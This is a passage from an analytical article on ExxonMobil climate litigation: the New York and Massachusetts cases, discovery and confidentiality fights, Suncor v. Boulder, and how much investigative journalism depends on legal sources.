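ExxonMobil replied that it used the two numbers for different purposes. Its forecasters used the $80 to estimate how much climate rules would reduce the world's demand for oil. Weaker demand lowered the expected oil price, and therefore the revenue that planners could expect from a project. The company used a separate "GHG (greenhouse gas) cost" to estimate what each project would pay for its own emissions, and it told planners to base this cost on local rules, where they knew them, instead of the standard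 figure.

This is a reasonable way to plan, and Alberta did have a law that charged companies for only part of their emissions. The weakness is that ExxonMobil's Alberta planners assumed the province would never tighten its rules, even though the company had told shareholders that it expected governments to do so.

The state also doubted that the $80 had much effect on revenue. Tom Eizember, who had run the planning group for ten years, testified that he "couldn't point to a specific link from one number to another". The company's expected oil and gas prices stayed flat even as its proxy cost rose, according to the New York Attorney General's post-trial brief (2019).

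### What the subpoenas turned up

The state's best evidence was in internal emails and presentations that a reporter would almost certainly not have found. In April 2010 ExxonMobil's greenhouse gas manager wrote to colleagues that the $40 in the planning guide was low and that $60 was "likely more realistic". A year later he suggested aligning the two figures. The manager who handled approval of the internal figures replied that Rex Tillerson, the chief executive, "has seemed happy with the difference previously".

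In May 2014, two months after the reports to shareholders, a new greenhouse gas manager recommended raising the internal figure. One reason, according to the speaker notes for a presentation to the company's Management Committee, was that "we have implied that we use" the public figure "when evaluating investments". ExxonMobil raised the guide's figures for developed countries the following month. When planners in Alberta tried the new numbers, they warned of "massive GHG costs" and "large write-downs", and went back to using existing law.

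Tillerson's 2016 remarks to shareholders also helped the state. He said that the company put its carbon price into all its economic models, and added, "So we choose to put it in as a cost." That is hard to reconcile with the defence that the proxy cost worked only through demand and revenue.

The documents show that managers knew about the difference and that at least one thought the reports gave the wrong impression, but not that anyone set out to cheat shareholders. ExxonMobil argued that it had no reason to deceive itself about future costs. That is true, but it doesn't answer the whole charge, because a company can gain from appearing more cautious than it is. In this case, two shareholder groups had dropped their resolutions.

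### The claims the state dropped

Letitia James had become attorney general by the time the trial opened in October 2019. Justice Barry Ostrager decided both the facts and the law because there was no jury. On the last day, James's office withdrew two of its four claims, common-law fraud and equitable fraud. Ostrager treated both as requiring proof that the company knew it was deceiving people and that investors had relied on its statements. The two remaining claims, under the Martin Act and a similar state law, required neither.

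Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case* (2019) called the abandoned claims the most damning of the four and reported that the state's lawyer gave no explanation. The New York Attorney General gave one in December, in a letter to a federal appeals court where ExxonMobil was challenging the investigation. A change in the law after the lawsuit began had given the state as long to sue under the two statutes as it had for common-law fraud, so the abandoned claims could no longer add to what the state might win. The Attorney General called them redundant and denied having conceded that there was no fraud.

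That may be right about the remedies, but it doesn't explain why the office waited until closing arguments to withdraw the claims. They were also the hardest to prove, since the state had produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. ExxonMobil objected to the withdrawal and asked for a judgment on the merits. Ostrager thought a judgment unnecessary because the state had failed to prove the easier claims and so could not have proved the harder ones.

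### Why Exxon won

In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Ostrager (2019) dismissed the rest of the case on 10 December, after twelve days of trial and eighteen witnesses. He described three and a half years of investigation and discovery in which ExxonMobil had produced millions of pages and made dozens of witnesses available for interviews and depositions. The state had to show that the company had more likely than not made a materially misleading statement. A statement was material if a reasonable investor would have considered it important alongside everything else the company had published.

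Ostrager decided that the statements were not misleading because ExxonMobil had disclosed both measures by 2014. One of its 2014 reports said that business units had to include GHG costs "where appropriate". He conceded that the company could perhaps have printed that paragraph in bold type, but he thought the paragraph matched what the company did.

The state had a decent answer to this. The phrase comes in the middle of a passage about the proxy cost, and nothing indicates that the subject has changed. The PricewaterhouseCoopers auditor, who had worked on ExxonMobil's accounts for years, testified that he had used the two terms interchangeably as late as 2017. Ostrager's opinion does not mention the May 2014 speaker notes. He wrote that no witness supported the state's theory about why the company had raised its internal figures, and that managers had been considering the change for at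 least four years. Both points could be true and the notes would be no less awkward for ExxonMobil.

The state did much worse at showing that any of this mattered to investors. Its lawyers told the judge that they would call investors who had been misled, but they called none. Roger Read, an analyst at Wells Fargo, didn't read the 2014 reports until about a year after they came out, and they didn't change his view of the company. When one of the state's experts put the higher carbon cost into 27 of ExxonMobil's internal models, every project still made money, with an average return of 12.7% a year. ExxonMobil didn't use most of those models to make investment decisions, and the expert admitted that he didn't understand some of them.

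Another expert, Eli Bartov, looked for falls in the share price when the truth supposedly came out. He found one statistically significant drop, in January 2016, after the Los Angeles Times reported that California was investigating whether Exxon had lied about climate change. That story had nothing to do with proxy costs. It concerned the older "Exxon Knew" allegations about climate science, which were no longer part of the state's case. Even those allegations may not explain the drop, since the share price had not reacted significantly to news of New York's own investigation two months earlier.

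Ostrager was right that this was thin evidence, but some of his reasoning went too far. He wrote that no reasonable investor in 2013 to 2016 would act on assumptions about costs "20+ or 30+ years in the future". The years in question, 2030 and 2040, were 14 to 27 years away. Read had also testified that it was important to know whether a company counted climate rules among its expenses, and had described ExxonMobil to clients as "ahead of the curve".

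In a January 2020 letter, the New York Attorney General (2020) argued that Ostrager had wrongly considered only decisions to buy or sell shares, when investors also vote and press companies to change. That objection has some merit, because shareholders had withdrawn resolutions in response to the 2014 reports. But Natasha Lamb, who had filed one of those resolutions, testified that she thought the company had published its reports in good faith, and James decided not to appeal.

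The ruling settles very little about what Exxon knew in 1982 or why it expressed doubt in 1997. Ostrager wrote that nothing in it was "intended to absolve ExxonMobil from responsibility for contributing to climate change", and that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". He complained of "politically motivated statements" by Schneiderman, though before the trial he had dismissed ExxonMobil's defence that state officials had acted improperly.

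James said the company had been "compelled to answer publicly" for the first time. This was true in a limited sense, since Tillerson testified under oath and the state put scores of internal models and memos into evidence. But the alleged misstatements dated from late 2013 to 2016, so most of what the state had collected about earlier years was outside the scope of the trial.

### What the Journal found in the files

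*Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change*, by Christopher Matthews and Collin Eaton, described some of the unused material in The Wall Street Journal on 14 September 2023, nearly four years after the ruling. The reporters had reviewed summaries of the documents that ExxonMobil's lawyers considered most significant among the millions of pages handed to New York. The documents had stayed private because the attorney general had narrowed the case. The article does not identify the source of the summaries.

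A summary can leave out context, and lawyers preparing a defence pick out whatever might hurt their client, so these papers are probably more damaging than average. But it would be hard to accuse the company's critics of choosing them.

Several of the documents concern what Tillerson was willing to say in public. After a meeting in 2011, his chief of staff, William Colton, told colleagues that Tillerson wanted the words "weather extremes and storms" deleted from a draft disclosure about carbon emissions. Colton wrote that even mentioning a possible connection between climate change and weather might give the idea "more credibility than he would like". This is better evidence of intent than anything the reporters had in 2015, because it records an edit, who wanted it and why.

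Tillerson's apparent changes to a speech at Stanford in February 2009 are less telling. He crossed out a line saying that oil, gas and coal would not meet all the world's needs to 2030, and later wrote that greater energy efficiency was the most cost-effective step. A month earlier, one of his planning managers had written that emissions would keep rising "despite aggressive efficiency gains". The two statements about efficiency are compatible, since it could be the most cost-effective step and still not be enough to stop emissions from rising.

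The best-known email is from 2012 and concerns the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. Scientists working for the panel had warned of what would happen if the world warmed by more than 4°C by 2100, the panel's worst case. Tillerson thought this scenario "not credible". Haroon Kheshgi, the company's leading climate scientist, told colleagues that Tillerson wanted to engage with the panel "to influence" it as well as to gather information.

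Companies and governments routinely try to influence the panel, and some ways of doing so, such as commenting on a draft, are legitimate. Chris Field, who helped lead one of the panel's working groups at the time, rejected Tillerson's view of the science, but said that the panel's procedures prevent undue influence and that the Exxon scientists he had dealt with were professional. The article gives no sign that Tillerson got what the email shows he wanted.

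The summaries also describe board meetings, which the 2015 reporters had been unable to report on. At a 2012 meeting, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a director and former head of Nestlé, said that "money and effort spent on climate change is misplaced". In April 2015, after a presentation on climate science, Tillerson told the board that the international target of limiting warming to 2°C was "something magical" and asked, "Who is to say 2.5 is not good enough". That December the company publicly supported the Paris climate agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

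The contrast is real, but Tillerson's remark was mainly about cost, and someone can accept the science and still think a target is too expensive. Other items in the article are even weaker. In 2008, after the company said it would stop funding groups that questioned climate science, a manager supported helping the American Petroleum Institute with a paper on "uncertainty in measuring GHGs". The Journal presents this as casting doubt on climate science, but measuring emissions is a real technical problem. In 2012 a researcher asked whether any sceptical arguments were still credible enough to investigate, a normal question for a scientist.

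Darren Woods, who succeeded Tillerson as chief executive in 2017, told the Journal, "I know how this information looks—when taken out of context, it seems bad". He called his former colleagues people of good intent, said the old emails and notes did not matter, and pointed to the billions of dollars the company was spending to reduce emissions. He did not dispute that the papers were genuine. Tillerson declined to comment, and ExxonMobil did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. The company has the originals and could publish them if context would make the emails look better.

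### Frank Sprow's memo

The oldest paper in the article matters most to the 2015 story. In it, a few months after James Hansen's 1988 testimony, Frank Sprow, the head of corporate research, warned colleagues that a worldwide consensus in favour of action could have "substantial negative impacts on Exxon". He wrote that any further greenhouse research in his division should mainly aim to "protect the value of our resources (oil, gas, coal)" and "preserve Exxon's business options".

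According to Sprow, Exxon adopted the memo as policy, stopped most of its own climate research, paid universities and other organisations to do it instead, and redirected his division towards "science to support our business".

It isn't certain how the Journal obtained the memo. The newspaper doesn't say outright that it was in the New York files. Michigan Public describes the internal documents the Journal reported on as part of the New York lawsuit and includes the memo in its account of them. The 2015 subpoena also covered research papers back to 1977, so ExxonMobil would have had to hand over a memo about the purpose of its greenhouse research if it still had a copy. The memo therefore most likely became available through compelled disclosure, but the reporters also interviewed former executives, including Sprow, and any of them could have kept a copy.

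The claim that the memo became policy certainly came from an interview. It rests on Sprow's memory of events some 35 years earlier, though he was in a good position to know and had little to gain from saying so. Without his account, the memo would be a recommendation with no proof that anyone followed it, like the "Emphasize the uncertainty" draft of August 1988 that the Los Angeles Times team had found in Texas.

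Sprow's memo also deals with what Exxon should study, while the Texas draft deals with what it should tell the public. Together they make it more likely that managers reconsidered the whole subject in the second half of 1988, but neither shows who approved the public position.

No archive held Tillerson's emails, so New York had needed a subpoena to get them, and they remained unpublished after the trial. When the Journal's article appeared, prosecutors and lawyers in other climate cases were still trying to obtain some of the same documents.

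## Massachusetts, Congress and the Supreme Court

New York lost its case in 2019, but Massachusetts is still pursuing ExxonMobil. On 19 April 2016 the state's attorney general, Maura Healey, sent the company a civil investigative demand, an order that lets an attorney general or agency obtain records before suing. She was investigating whether ExxonMobil had broken the state's consumer protection law in marketing and selling fossil fuels. In April 2026 the state put some of its evidence in a public court file.

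### Six years of preliminary fights

ExxonMobil asked a Massachusetts court in June 2016 to cancel the demand, and it also sued in federal court in Texas. Fortune (2017) reported that a Massachusetts judge, Heidi Brieger, refused to excuse the company from handing over decades of documents. ExxonMobil appealed, but on 13 April 2018, almost two years after its first request, the state's highest court also ruled that Healey could ask for the records, according to TheBlaze's *Massachusetts court deals blow to ExxonMobil* (2018).

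Healey sued ExxonMobil on 24 October 2019, while the New York trial was under way. The company's lawyers, busy with that trial, had asked for more time to meet her office first, but a judge refused. According to the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, her claims covered the carbon prices at issue in New York and also accused ExxonMobil of hiding climate risks from investors, advertising its products misleadingly and greenwashing (exaggerating how much it does for the environment).

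Exxon's old research therefore matters more in Massachusetts than it did in New York. A lawyer can use the 1982 memos to argue that the company knew better when it wrote its later advertisements. A Massachusetts judge wrote in February 2022 that what Exxon knew about climate change, and when, "is central to the case". Metro's *Petition to Perpetuate Testimony Under ORCP 37* (2023), an Oregon court filing, reproduces the order.

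ExxonMobil first moved the lawsuit to federal court. In March 2020 a judge there sent it back, saying the issue was not "in any substantial doubt". The company then asked the state court to dismiss the case, partly under a law that protects people from lawsuits meant to punish them for petitioning the government. Filing a special motion under this law freezes discovery until a judge rules on the motion.

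The company argued that it had made its statements to influence policymakers and the public on energy policy. In June 2021 the judge found that the statements seemed aimed at people who might buy the company's shares or fuel. ExxonMobil appealed, and in May 2022 the state's highest court held that the law does not apply to any of the attorney general's enforcement cases, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Resolving the question took nearly two years from July 2020, when ExxonMobil announced the motion.

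Formal discovery had apparently not begun by February 2022, more than two years after Healey sued. But the attorney general had already been gathering evidence for nearly six years, as ExxonMobil's lawyers complained in their *Memorandum of Law of Exxon Mobil Corporation in Opposition*. An attorney general can collect records before suing, but a city or a private plaintiff usually can't, and has to win these preliminary arguments before it sees any internal documents.

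### Each side's demands

ExxonMobil used discovery to make its own demands. In July 2024 a Massachusetts judge ruled on eight motions to force answers, six of them from ExxonMobil. The company sought documents about the attorney general's investigation, the state's own use of fossil fuels and its investments in energy companies, as well as the internal communications of a wind energy developer. The judge called the requests about the investigation "extraordinarily broad" and denied most of what the company sought, but he made the state explain more fully why it considered certain statements deceptive.

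The state had mixed success with its own two motions. The judge held ExxonMobil to its earlier agreements about which documents it would produce. He did not make the company say more about oil reserves it might have to leave in the ground, or about an advertising claim that a fuel "keeps your engine 2x cleaner".

In April 2025 the state won a narrower dispute over two documents held by the consulting firm McKinsey. One was a draft presentation with comments from an ExxonMobil lawyer, and the other was notes from interviews with the company's lawyers about regulation and risk. The judge ruled that privilege did not cover them because ExxonMobil had not shown that its lawyers needed McKinsey's business advice to communicate with their client. The state needed this ruling to get the documents, but the ruling did not make them public.

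ExxonMobil also sued Massachusetts in 2025 over the state's response to a public records request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026). In a separate case about plastics, it has subpoenaed years of records from scientists who are not involved in the case, according to *Exxon targets scientists with subpoenas in response to a plastics lawsuit* (Sanders, 2026), published by a campaigning news site. A company may have good reasons to test the research its opponents rely on, but such demands could also make scientists more reluctant to help with future investigations.

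### Joseph Weissman's deposition

By early 2026 Massachusetts was preparing to question company witnesses. ExxonMobil asked the judge to limit the questioning, calling the state's plan a "massive fishing expedition". *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, 2026) reported that the plan covered hundreds of topics, some dating back nearly 50 years.

ExxonMobil had a fair complaint about the burden. Few people can testify from memory about 1977, so the company would have to prepare its witnesses from old files, topic by topic. But a limit on old topics could also exclude the late 1980s, which the public record covers least.

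Massachusetts opposed the limit in April and attached evidence to show why its topics were relevant. ExxonMobil's attempt to narrow discovery therefore led the state to make public some of what it had already obtained in discovery. Few people noticed at first. Inside Climate News covered the filings almost six months later, on 7 October, in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026).

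Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former programme to make fuel from algae, called the project a "dead end". In a deposition, a lawyer asked him whether a company press release was misleading. "All the clauses in there are patently false," Weissman answered. "And I told them so." *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg and Arkush, 2026), an opinion piece supporting the climate lawsuits, dates the release to 2018 and describes it as presenting algae fuel as a climate solution that ExxonMobil would soon produce at scale.

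EcoPortal's *Un senador acusa a ExxonMobil de fingir compromiso climático con un biocombustible* (2026) reports that he thought ExxonMobil's target of 10,000 barrels of algae biofuel a day by 2025 was impossible. Even if the company had met it, that output would have equaled only about 0.01% of the roughly 100 million barrels of oil the world uses each day.

The witnesses in the 2015 reporting could describe what Exxon's scientists knew, but none of them said under oath that he had told the company a particular public statement was false. Weissman had worked on the project himself, and he could have faced prosecution for perjury if he had lied.

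His answer doesn't establish who "they" were or when he told them. EcoPortal dates his statement to 2019, which can hardly be the date of the deposition, since discovery in the case had apparently not begun by 2022. It may be when he objected inside the company, which would be after the 2018 release. His warning would then be evidence against ExxonMobil only for repeating the claim. Regunberg and Arkush obscure the timing by describing his words as an internal communication, when the quoted words are testimony about an earlier warning. An email from before the release would be much stronger evidence.

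Other documents support Weissman's view of the science but have the same problem with dates. ExxonMobil researchers warned in 2020 that algae produced only a fraction of the targeted oil outside the laboratory, while executives kept promoting the fuel to investors, according to Business Report's *ExxonMobil promoted a biofuels breakthrough despite internal doubts*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. This is good evidence about what the company said from 2020 onwards, but it can't show that anybody knew the 2018 release was false when the company issued it.

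According to an internal memo, the algae advertising was meant to make consumers "believe ExxonMobil is committed to helping solve climate change". Most companies that advertise their research want something similar, so the memo matters only if the commitment was hollow. Spending figures might help settle that, but the company's critics disagree about them. Regunberg and Arkush write that ExxonMobil spent nearly half as much on advertising the research as on the research itself. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, as quoted by EcoPortal, claims that it spent more on the advertising than on the research. ExxonMobil denies misleading consumers or investors and says the allegations have no basis.

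The algae evidence concerns a recent product, so it doesn't help explain why Exxon began to stress doubt about climate science around 1989. The two sides returned to court on 20 May 2026, but the Climate Litigation Database lists no decision on ExxonMobil's request to limit the questioning.

### The 1992 Arctic paper

The state's filing also included the paper "Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations". Regunberg and Arkush present it as a new discovery and ask how many more reports like it the companies are "sitting on". The Los Angeles Times had described what looks like the same work eleven years earlier, in an article about Ken Croasdale's Arctic research.

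| | Los Angeles Times, 2015 | Paper in the Massachusetts filing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the work | 1992 | 1992 |
| Place | Beaufort Sea | Beaufort Sea |
| Form | Talk to academics and government researchers | Paper |
| Effect on costs | Warming "can only help lower exploration and development costs" | Operations "will become easier and less costly" |

The title also fits *Impacts of climate change on resource management in the north*, the proceedings of the symposium where Croasdale almost certainly gave the talk, which covered offshore petroleum operations. Regunberg and Arkush do not name the paper's author, so the match is not certain, but it is very unlikely that two people reached the same conclusion about the same sea in the same year for the same company.

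If the match is right, discovery partly repeated what journalists had already reported, and the journalists were repeating something Croasdale had said in public. Anyone could buy the proceedings, so ExxonMobil was not withholding them. The state's lawyers still had good reason to file the paper, because a judge decides on the evidence before the court and can't rely on an old newspaper story. But readers who assume everything in a court filing was secret will overestimate what discovery has added.

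### What Congress obtained

The House Oversight Committee used subpoenas in 2021 and 2022 to get records from ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron, BP and their trade associations. Democrats lost control of the House in January 2023 and could no longer enforce the subpoenas. In 2024, the committee's Democrats and the Senate Budget Committee, which Whitehouse chaired, published a joint report on the material, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*.

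The papers revealed most about how ExxonMobil had reacted to the 2015 stories. The company had publicly accused the reporters of choosing statements selectively, but Inside Climate News reported that ExxonMobil's staff did not dispute the findings in private. Inside Climate News was involved in the dispute, but the released papers support its account. The papers also include Croasdale's complaint about the Los Angeles Times article, so at least one person close to the company objected to how the reporters had used their evidence.

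Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Brown University who studies the industry's lobbying, told the site that the documents were "verifying what we already thought was going on". He thought they added credibility to earlier research showing that companies had kept working to slow climate action while publicly supporting the Paris agreement. He also expected the documents about algae advertising to help Massachusetts.

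Even at the Senate Budget Committee's 2024 hearing, much of the evidence had been found without subpoenas. Geoffrey Supran, who had counted and scored Exxon's documents, testified that scholars, journalists and advocacy groups had uncovered thousands of pages. These included a 1959 speech in which the physicist Edward Teller warned the oil industry about warming "sufficient to melt the ice cap and submerge New York".

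Whitehouse and his colleagues accused the companies of withholding or censoring more than 4,000 documents, according to EcoPortal. That is a small number compared with the more than 2 million pages the committee had subpoenaed, but a few sets of board minutes could matter more than a million pages of routine email. Some of the documents may have been properly privileged.

A court is better than Congress at settling such disputes. The Massachusetts judge examined ExxonMobil's claim to the two McKinsey papers and rejected it. If a company refuses a congressional committee, the committee has to vote to hold it in contempt and then persuade prosecutors or a judge to act, and an election can come before it finishes. Congress still informed the public faster than Massachusetts did. It published a large collection of documents about three years after the first subpoenas, partly because its members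 wanted people to read them.

### Confidentiality orders

Lawyers in a lawsuit work under different rules. In the spring of 2022, before the appeal was over, Massachusetts and ExxonMobil filed a *Joint Motion for Entry of Confidentiality Stipulation and Protective Order*. The state had agreed to confidentiality before it began serious discovery. Lawyers often accept confidentiality because the other side then hands over documents with fewer arguments. The public is worse off, because nobody in the courtroom argues for its right to see them.

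Vermont sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies on similar grounds in 2021, and the parties disagreed about how far the secrecy should extend. Both sides accepted that documents marked "confidential" or "highly confidential" should stay within the case, and that nobody should upload them to certain AI tools. The companies wanted the same limit on everything they produced, marked or not. They warned that opponents might otherwise use the documents for bad publicity, political campaigns or new lawsuits.

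Judge Megan Shafritz rejected this on 4 June 2026, in the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026). Good cause for a protective order requires a specific and serious injury, and she found the companies' fears too vague, since the possibility that documents might become public was not enough. The companies had pointed to four orders from other climate cases. She gave these orders little weight because the parties had agreed to at least two of them and the companies cited no legal analysis by the judges who approved them.

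Shafritz quoted a federal appeals court as saying that discovery is "presumptively public". Under that presumption, a lawyer can release a document unless an order forbids it, but reporters have no right to demand it. The companies also choose which of their own documents to mark confidential, and the state might not challenge the marking on a document that doesn't help its case.

The Vermont order therefore makes it easier for the state to publish an unmarked memo but does not require it to. In Massachusetts, Weissman's testimony became public because the state needed it to win an argument about the scope of discovery. Reporters can get such documents only if lawyers choose to file them, and they have to notice the filing.

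### Witnesses in their eighties

Witnesses may also die before they can testify if a case is delayed. In early 2022 Massachusetts asked to question two of InsideClimate News's 2015 sources immediately instead of waiting for the appeal to end. Martin Hoffert, the physicist who had worked with Exxon on climate models, was 83. Richard Werthamer, Henry Shaw's former boss, was about 87.

ExxonMobil objected that taking depositions before the exchange of documents would amount to "trial by ambush". The judge called this "rather hyperbolic", since both men had already spoken publicly and Exxon, their former employer, presumably had plenty of information about them. He accepted that the lawyers might have to question the men again when more documents emerged, but did not think this justified the risk of losing their testimony. On 8 February he gave the state 60 days to take the depositions, unless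 everyone agreed on another date.

In December 2023 Metro, the regional government for the Portland, Oregon, area, also asked to depose Hoffert. Metro had not yet sued anyone, but Oregon lets a possible plaintiff record testimony before filing a lawsuit if waiting might cause a "failure or delay of justice". Hoffert was by then 85 and in fragile health, and his wife asked the court to limit questioning to three or four hours a day.

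Metro's lawyers blamed the companies for the urgency. They wrote that oil companies in earlier cases had given at least eight different reasons for moving lawsuits into federal court, and that appeals courts across the country had rejected them. The current wave of lawsuits seeking damages for climate harm had begun in 2017, but Metro said full discovery on liability and damages had not started in any of them. The lawyers were arguing for their client, but the Massachusetts judge had described much the same pattern in his own case.

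A deposition preserves a witness's testimony better than a newspaper interview does. The company's lawyers can cross-examine the witness, so a jury can usually hear the recording after he has died. But a deposition preserves only what the witness knows. Werthamer left Exxon in 1983 and Hoffert stopped consulting for it in 1987, so neither was there when managers were deciding what to tell the public in 1988 and 1989. The surviving directors who heard Duane LeVine's 1989 presentation would be more useful witnesses.

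### Suncor v. Boulder

The U.S. Supreme Court may now end many of these cases before they reach discovery. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor for money for damage from climate change, accusing the companies of misleading people about their part in causing it. Colorado's highest court refused to dismiss the case, the companies appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026.

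The justices have to decide whether federal law prevents state courts from hearing claims for harm caused by greenhouse gas emissions. The companies' best argument is that emissions cross every border, so a Colorado jury that awards damages for a warmer climate is in effect judging oil sold and burned worldwide, and each state could apply different rules. Boulder's side can reply that states have always punished deception and compensated their residents for injuries, and that a company can obey those laws by telling the truth about its products.

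Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, reported after the argument that the justices seemed divided and the outcome was open. They had not ruled by early December and may not do so until the middle of 2027.

Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that more than two dozen similar claims depend on the ruling. If the companies win broadly, judges will probably dismiss many of those lawsuits, and the plaintiffs will lose the power to demand documents. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warns in *What to Know About the Supreme Court's Big Climate Case* (2026) that communities could lose the right to compensation even where a company has broken state consumer protection laws.

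Massachusetts is in a safer position than Boulder because it is asking for penalties and an order to stop the deception, and does not need to prove that ExxonMobil's emissions damaged anything. The federal judge who returned its case to state court in 2020 found the claims "far afield" of any uniquely federal interest, but he was deciding only which court should hear the case. ExxonMobil would certainly try to use a broad ruling in *Suncor* to end the Massachusetts lawsuit too.

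The justices could also leave the law unsettled. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so only eight are taking part. If they split four to four, the Colorado decision will stand, but it won't bind courts in other states. Or they could decide that they took the case too early, because it hasn't gone to trial.

Regunberg and Arkush think the companies are fighting so hard mainly because they fear what discovery would reveal. That may be part of the reason, but the companies would have reason to fight even if their files showed no wrongdoing, because the damages could be enormous.

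A win for Boulder would not open the files quickly. Honolulu filed a similar lawsuit in March 2020, and the two sides argued over whether it could proceed until January 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the oil companies' appeal. Maine sued in November 2024 and was still arguing in January 2026 about which court should hear its case, according to MAP (2026), a case tracker run by an American manufacturers' campaign. Republican senators have also introduced a bill to protect energy companies from climate lawsuits. If it became law, it could end many of these cases even if Boulder wins.

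## What reporting without legal power depends on and costs

If the Supreme Court or Congress ends the climate lawsuits, reporters will also lose a source of documents. Many of the best-known investigative stories rely on documents that lawyers or regulators extracted. Roy Shapira, a law professor in Israel, tried to measure how many do.

### Counting the legal sources

In *Law as Source*, Shapira (2018) examined the 25 projects that won the Pulitzer Prize for Investigative Reporting from 1995 to 2015 (some years had joint winners). He added the print winners of a medal from Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), an American journalists' association, for a total of 48 projects after removing overlaps.

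Shapira counted court files, depositions and regulators' reports as legal sources, along with records that reporters had obtained under freedom of information laws, which let people request government files. He did not count other official papers, such as death records. He and a research assistant read the Pulitzer-winning articles and judged how different each would have been without its legal sources.

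| Role of legal sources | Meaning | Pulitzer winners |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The story would have been significantly different without them, or might not have run | 13 |
| Medium | The story would have stood without them, but they added important detail and credibility | 10 |
| Little or none | They added background at most | 3 |

The rows add up to 26, so Shapira must have counted one project twice. The count of 13 is probably right, because he also breaks it down by type of source. His main finding, that legal documents were crucial in over half of the winners, holds only narrowly. Moving one project out of the top row would lower the share to 48%.

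In four of the 13, the reporters relied mainly on freedom of information requests, which don't apply to private companies. The other nine, or 36% of all the winners, depended heavily on lawsuits or regulators' investigations. For the IRE medals, Shapira used the reporters' descriptions of their work. Of the 23 descriptions, 20 mention legal sources, but a mention is much weaker evidence of dependence than a judgement that the story needed them.

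Six of the 25 Pulitzer winners investigated private companies, and five of those six relied strongly on litigation or regulatory investigations. Steve Coll, the Columbia dean, told Shapira that when he teaches, "the first thing on the slides is: litigation". The exception among the six was the 2013 winner, on bribery by Walmart in Mexico. Its reporters used whistleblowers and internal documents, and matched the company's payments against zoning approvals.

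### Why reporters need the courts, and the reverse

Shapira's interviewees gave three reasons why companies are harder to investigate than governments. Politicians leak damaging information about their rivals, while companies seldom do. Officials are more willing than corporate employees to report wrongdoing. And the public has a legal right to many government records but very few company ones.

A lawsuit or an official investigation avoids all three problems by forcing the company to hand over information. But the people who obtain it often have little reason to publish it. A plaintiff may accept a larger settlement in return for secrecy, and a lawyer with one case may not know about fifty others like it. Reporters can connect the cases and explain the pattern to a large audience. The Boston Globe did this with child abuse in the Catholic Church. Its reporters noticed the pattern from the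 number of lawsuits against individual priests, then found evidence of a cover-up in internal church documents attached to court motions.

Court papers also make a story safer to publish. In many countries, a newspaper that accurately reports a court document is largely protected from defamation suits, as Shapira explains in *Law as Source*, a summary for the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

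Publicity can push officials to act. Shapira's oldest example is Ida Tarbell's 1904 book on the history of Standard Oil, Exxon's predecessor. Tarbell drew heavily on depositions and court records from earlier cases against the company. The attorney general moved to break up the monopoly only after her work appeared.

Shapira's sample contains only prize-winning stories, so it can't establish how often an investigation needs legal documents. It leaves out, for example, investigations that editors dropped because nobody had ever sued the company. Shapira argues that prize-winners, if anything, understate the role of law, because prize judges favour original digging. That is possible, but court records also make a story easier to prove, which could help it win.

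The coding also has a weakness. To call a source "strong," the two coders had to guess what the article would have looked like without it, and one of them had a theory to support. Kimberly Neuendorf made a similar objection to the Harvard count of Exxon's documents. But Shapira asked the prize-winning reporters for their own view, and most gave legal sources at least as much weight as he had.

### Where the Exxon stories fit

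The Exxon series is outside Shapira's sample because it was a 2016 finalist for a different Pulitzer, for public service. Its legal sources would probably have counted for little or nothing under his rules. The congressional hearing record that led Banerjee to Henry Shaw was a government document, but no court or regulator had forced Exxon to release it.

The reporters could investigate Exxon without legal power because the company was unusually open. Its scientists had published their research, its retired employees were willing to talk, and it had donated company papers. Without these sources, the reporters would have had little beyond Exxon's advertisements and speeches.

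Shapira expects reporters to struggle most where harm is spread over many people who don't know its cause. His example is a toxic chemical from a DuPont plant in West Virginia. The neighbours had it in their drinking water but couldn't sue over a chemical they had never heard of. Damage from climate change is spread even more widely, yet the reporting on Exxon came first and a New York subpoena followed within weeks.

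The 2015 stories gave new evidence and urgency to an existing plan to obtain Exxon's internal documents through legal action. New York had already been looking into Exxon for a year, and campaigners had wanted the company's files for longer. The *Defence Skeleton Argument*, a 2025 court filing by lawyers for a man accused of organising the hacking of Exxon's critics, quotes a report from a workshop that climate campaigners held in La Jolla, California, in 2012. According to the report, "a single sympathetic state attorney general" might bring important internal documents to light. The lawyers quote it to argue that the investigations were political, so their selection is partisan, but the quotation does show that campaigners were considering this route before the stories appeared.

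### Who paid for the time

The four InsideClimate News reporters spent eight months on Exxon while colleagues took over their usual work. If all four worked on nothing else, that is 32 months of labour. The Columbia team took about a year.

A newsroom can't recover most of that cost, because people benefit from an investigation whether or not they buy the newspaper. Shapira cites an estimate by the economist James Hamilton that a Washington Post series on police shootings produced $70 million in net benefits, mainly by saving lives. None of that went to the Post. American newspapers had also cut 40% of their jobs in about a decade. Shapira concludes that newsrooms will do too little of this work without outside money or information. Court files provide information for free, but the Exxon reporters didn't have them, so they depended more on grants.

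The Rockefeller charities that gave money to both newsrooms were set up by a family whose fortune came from Standard Oil. One of them, the Rockefeller Family Fund, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that it had paid for the Columbia team to find out what Exxon and other oil companies had really known about climate science, and when. Its money was therefore for work on a particular question, and the fund had a view about the answer.

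Kenneth Cohen of ExxonMobil sent a letter of complaint to Columbia's president in November 2015. He attacked the articles and their reporter, and objected that the project had not been open about taking money from groups that campaign against fossil fuels. He ended by mentioning the company's "numerous and productive relationships" with the university. He made no threat, but the remark can easily be read as a warning.

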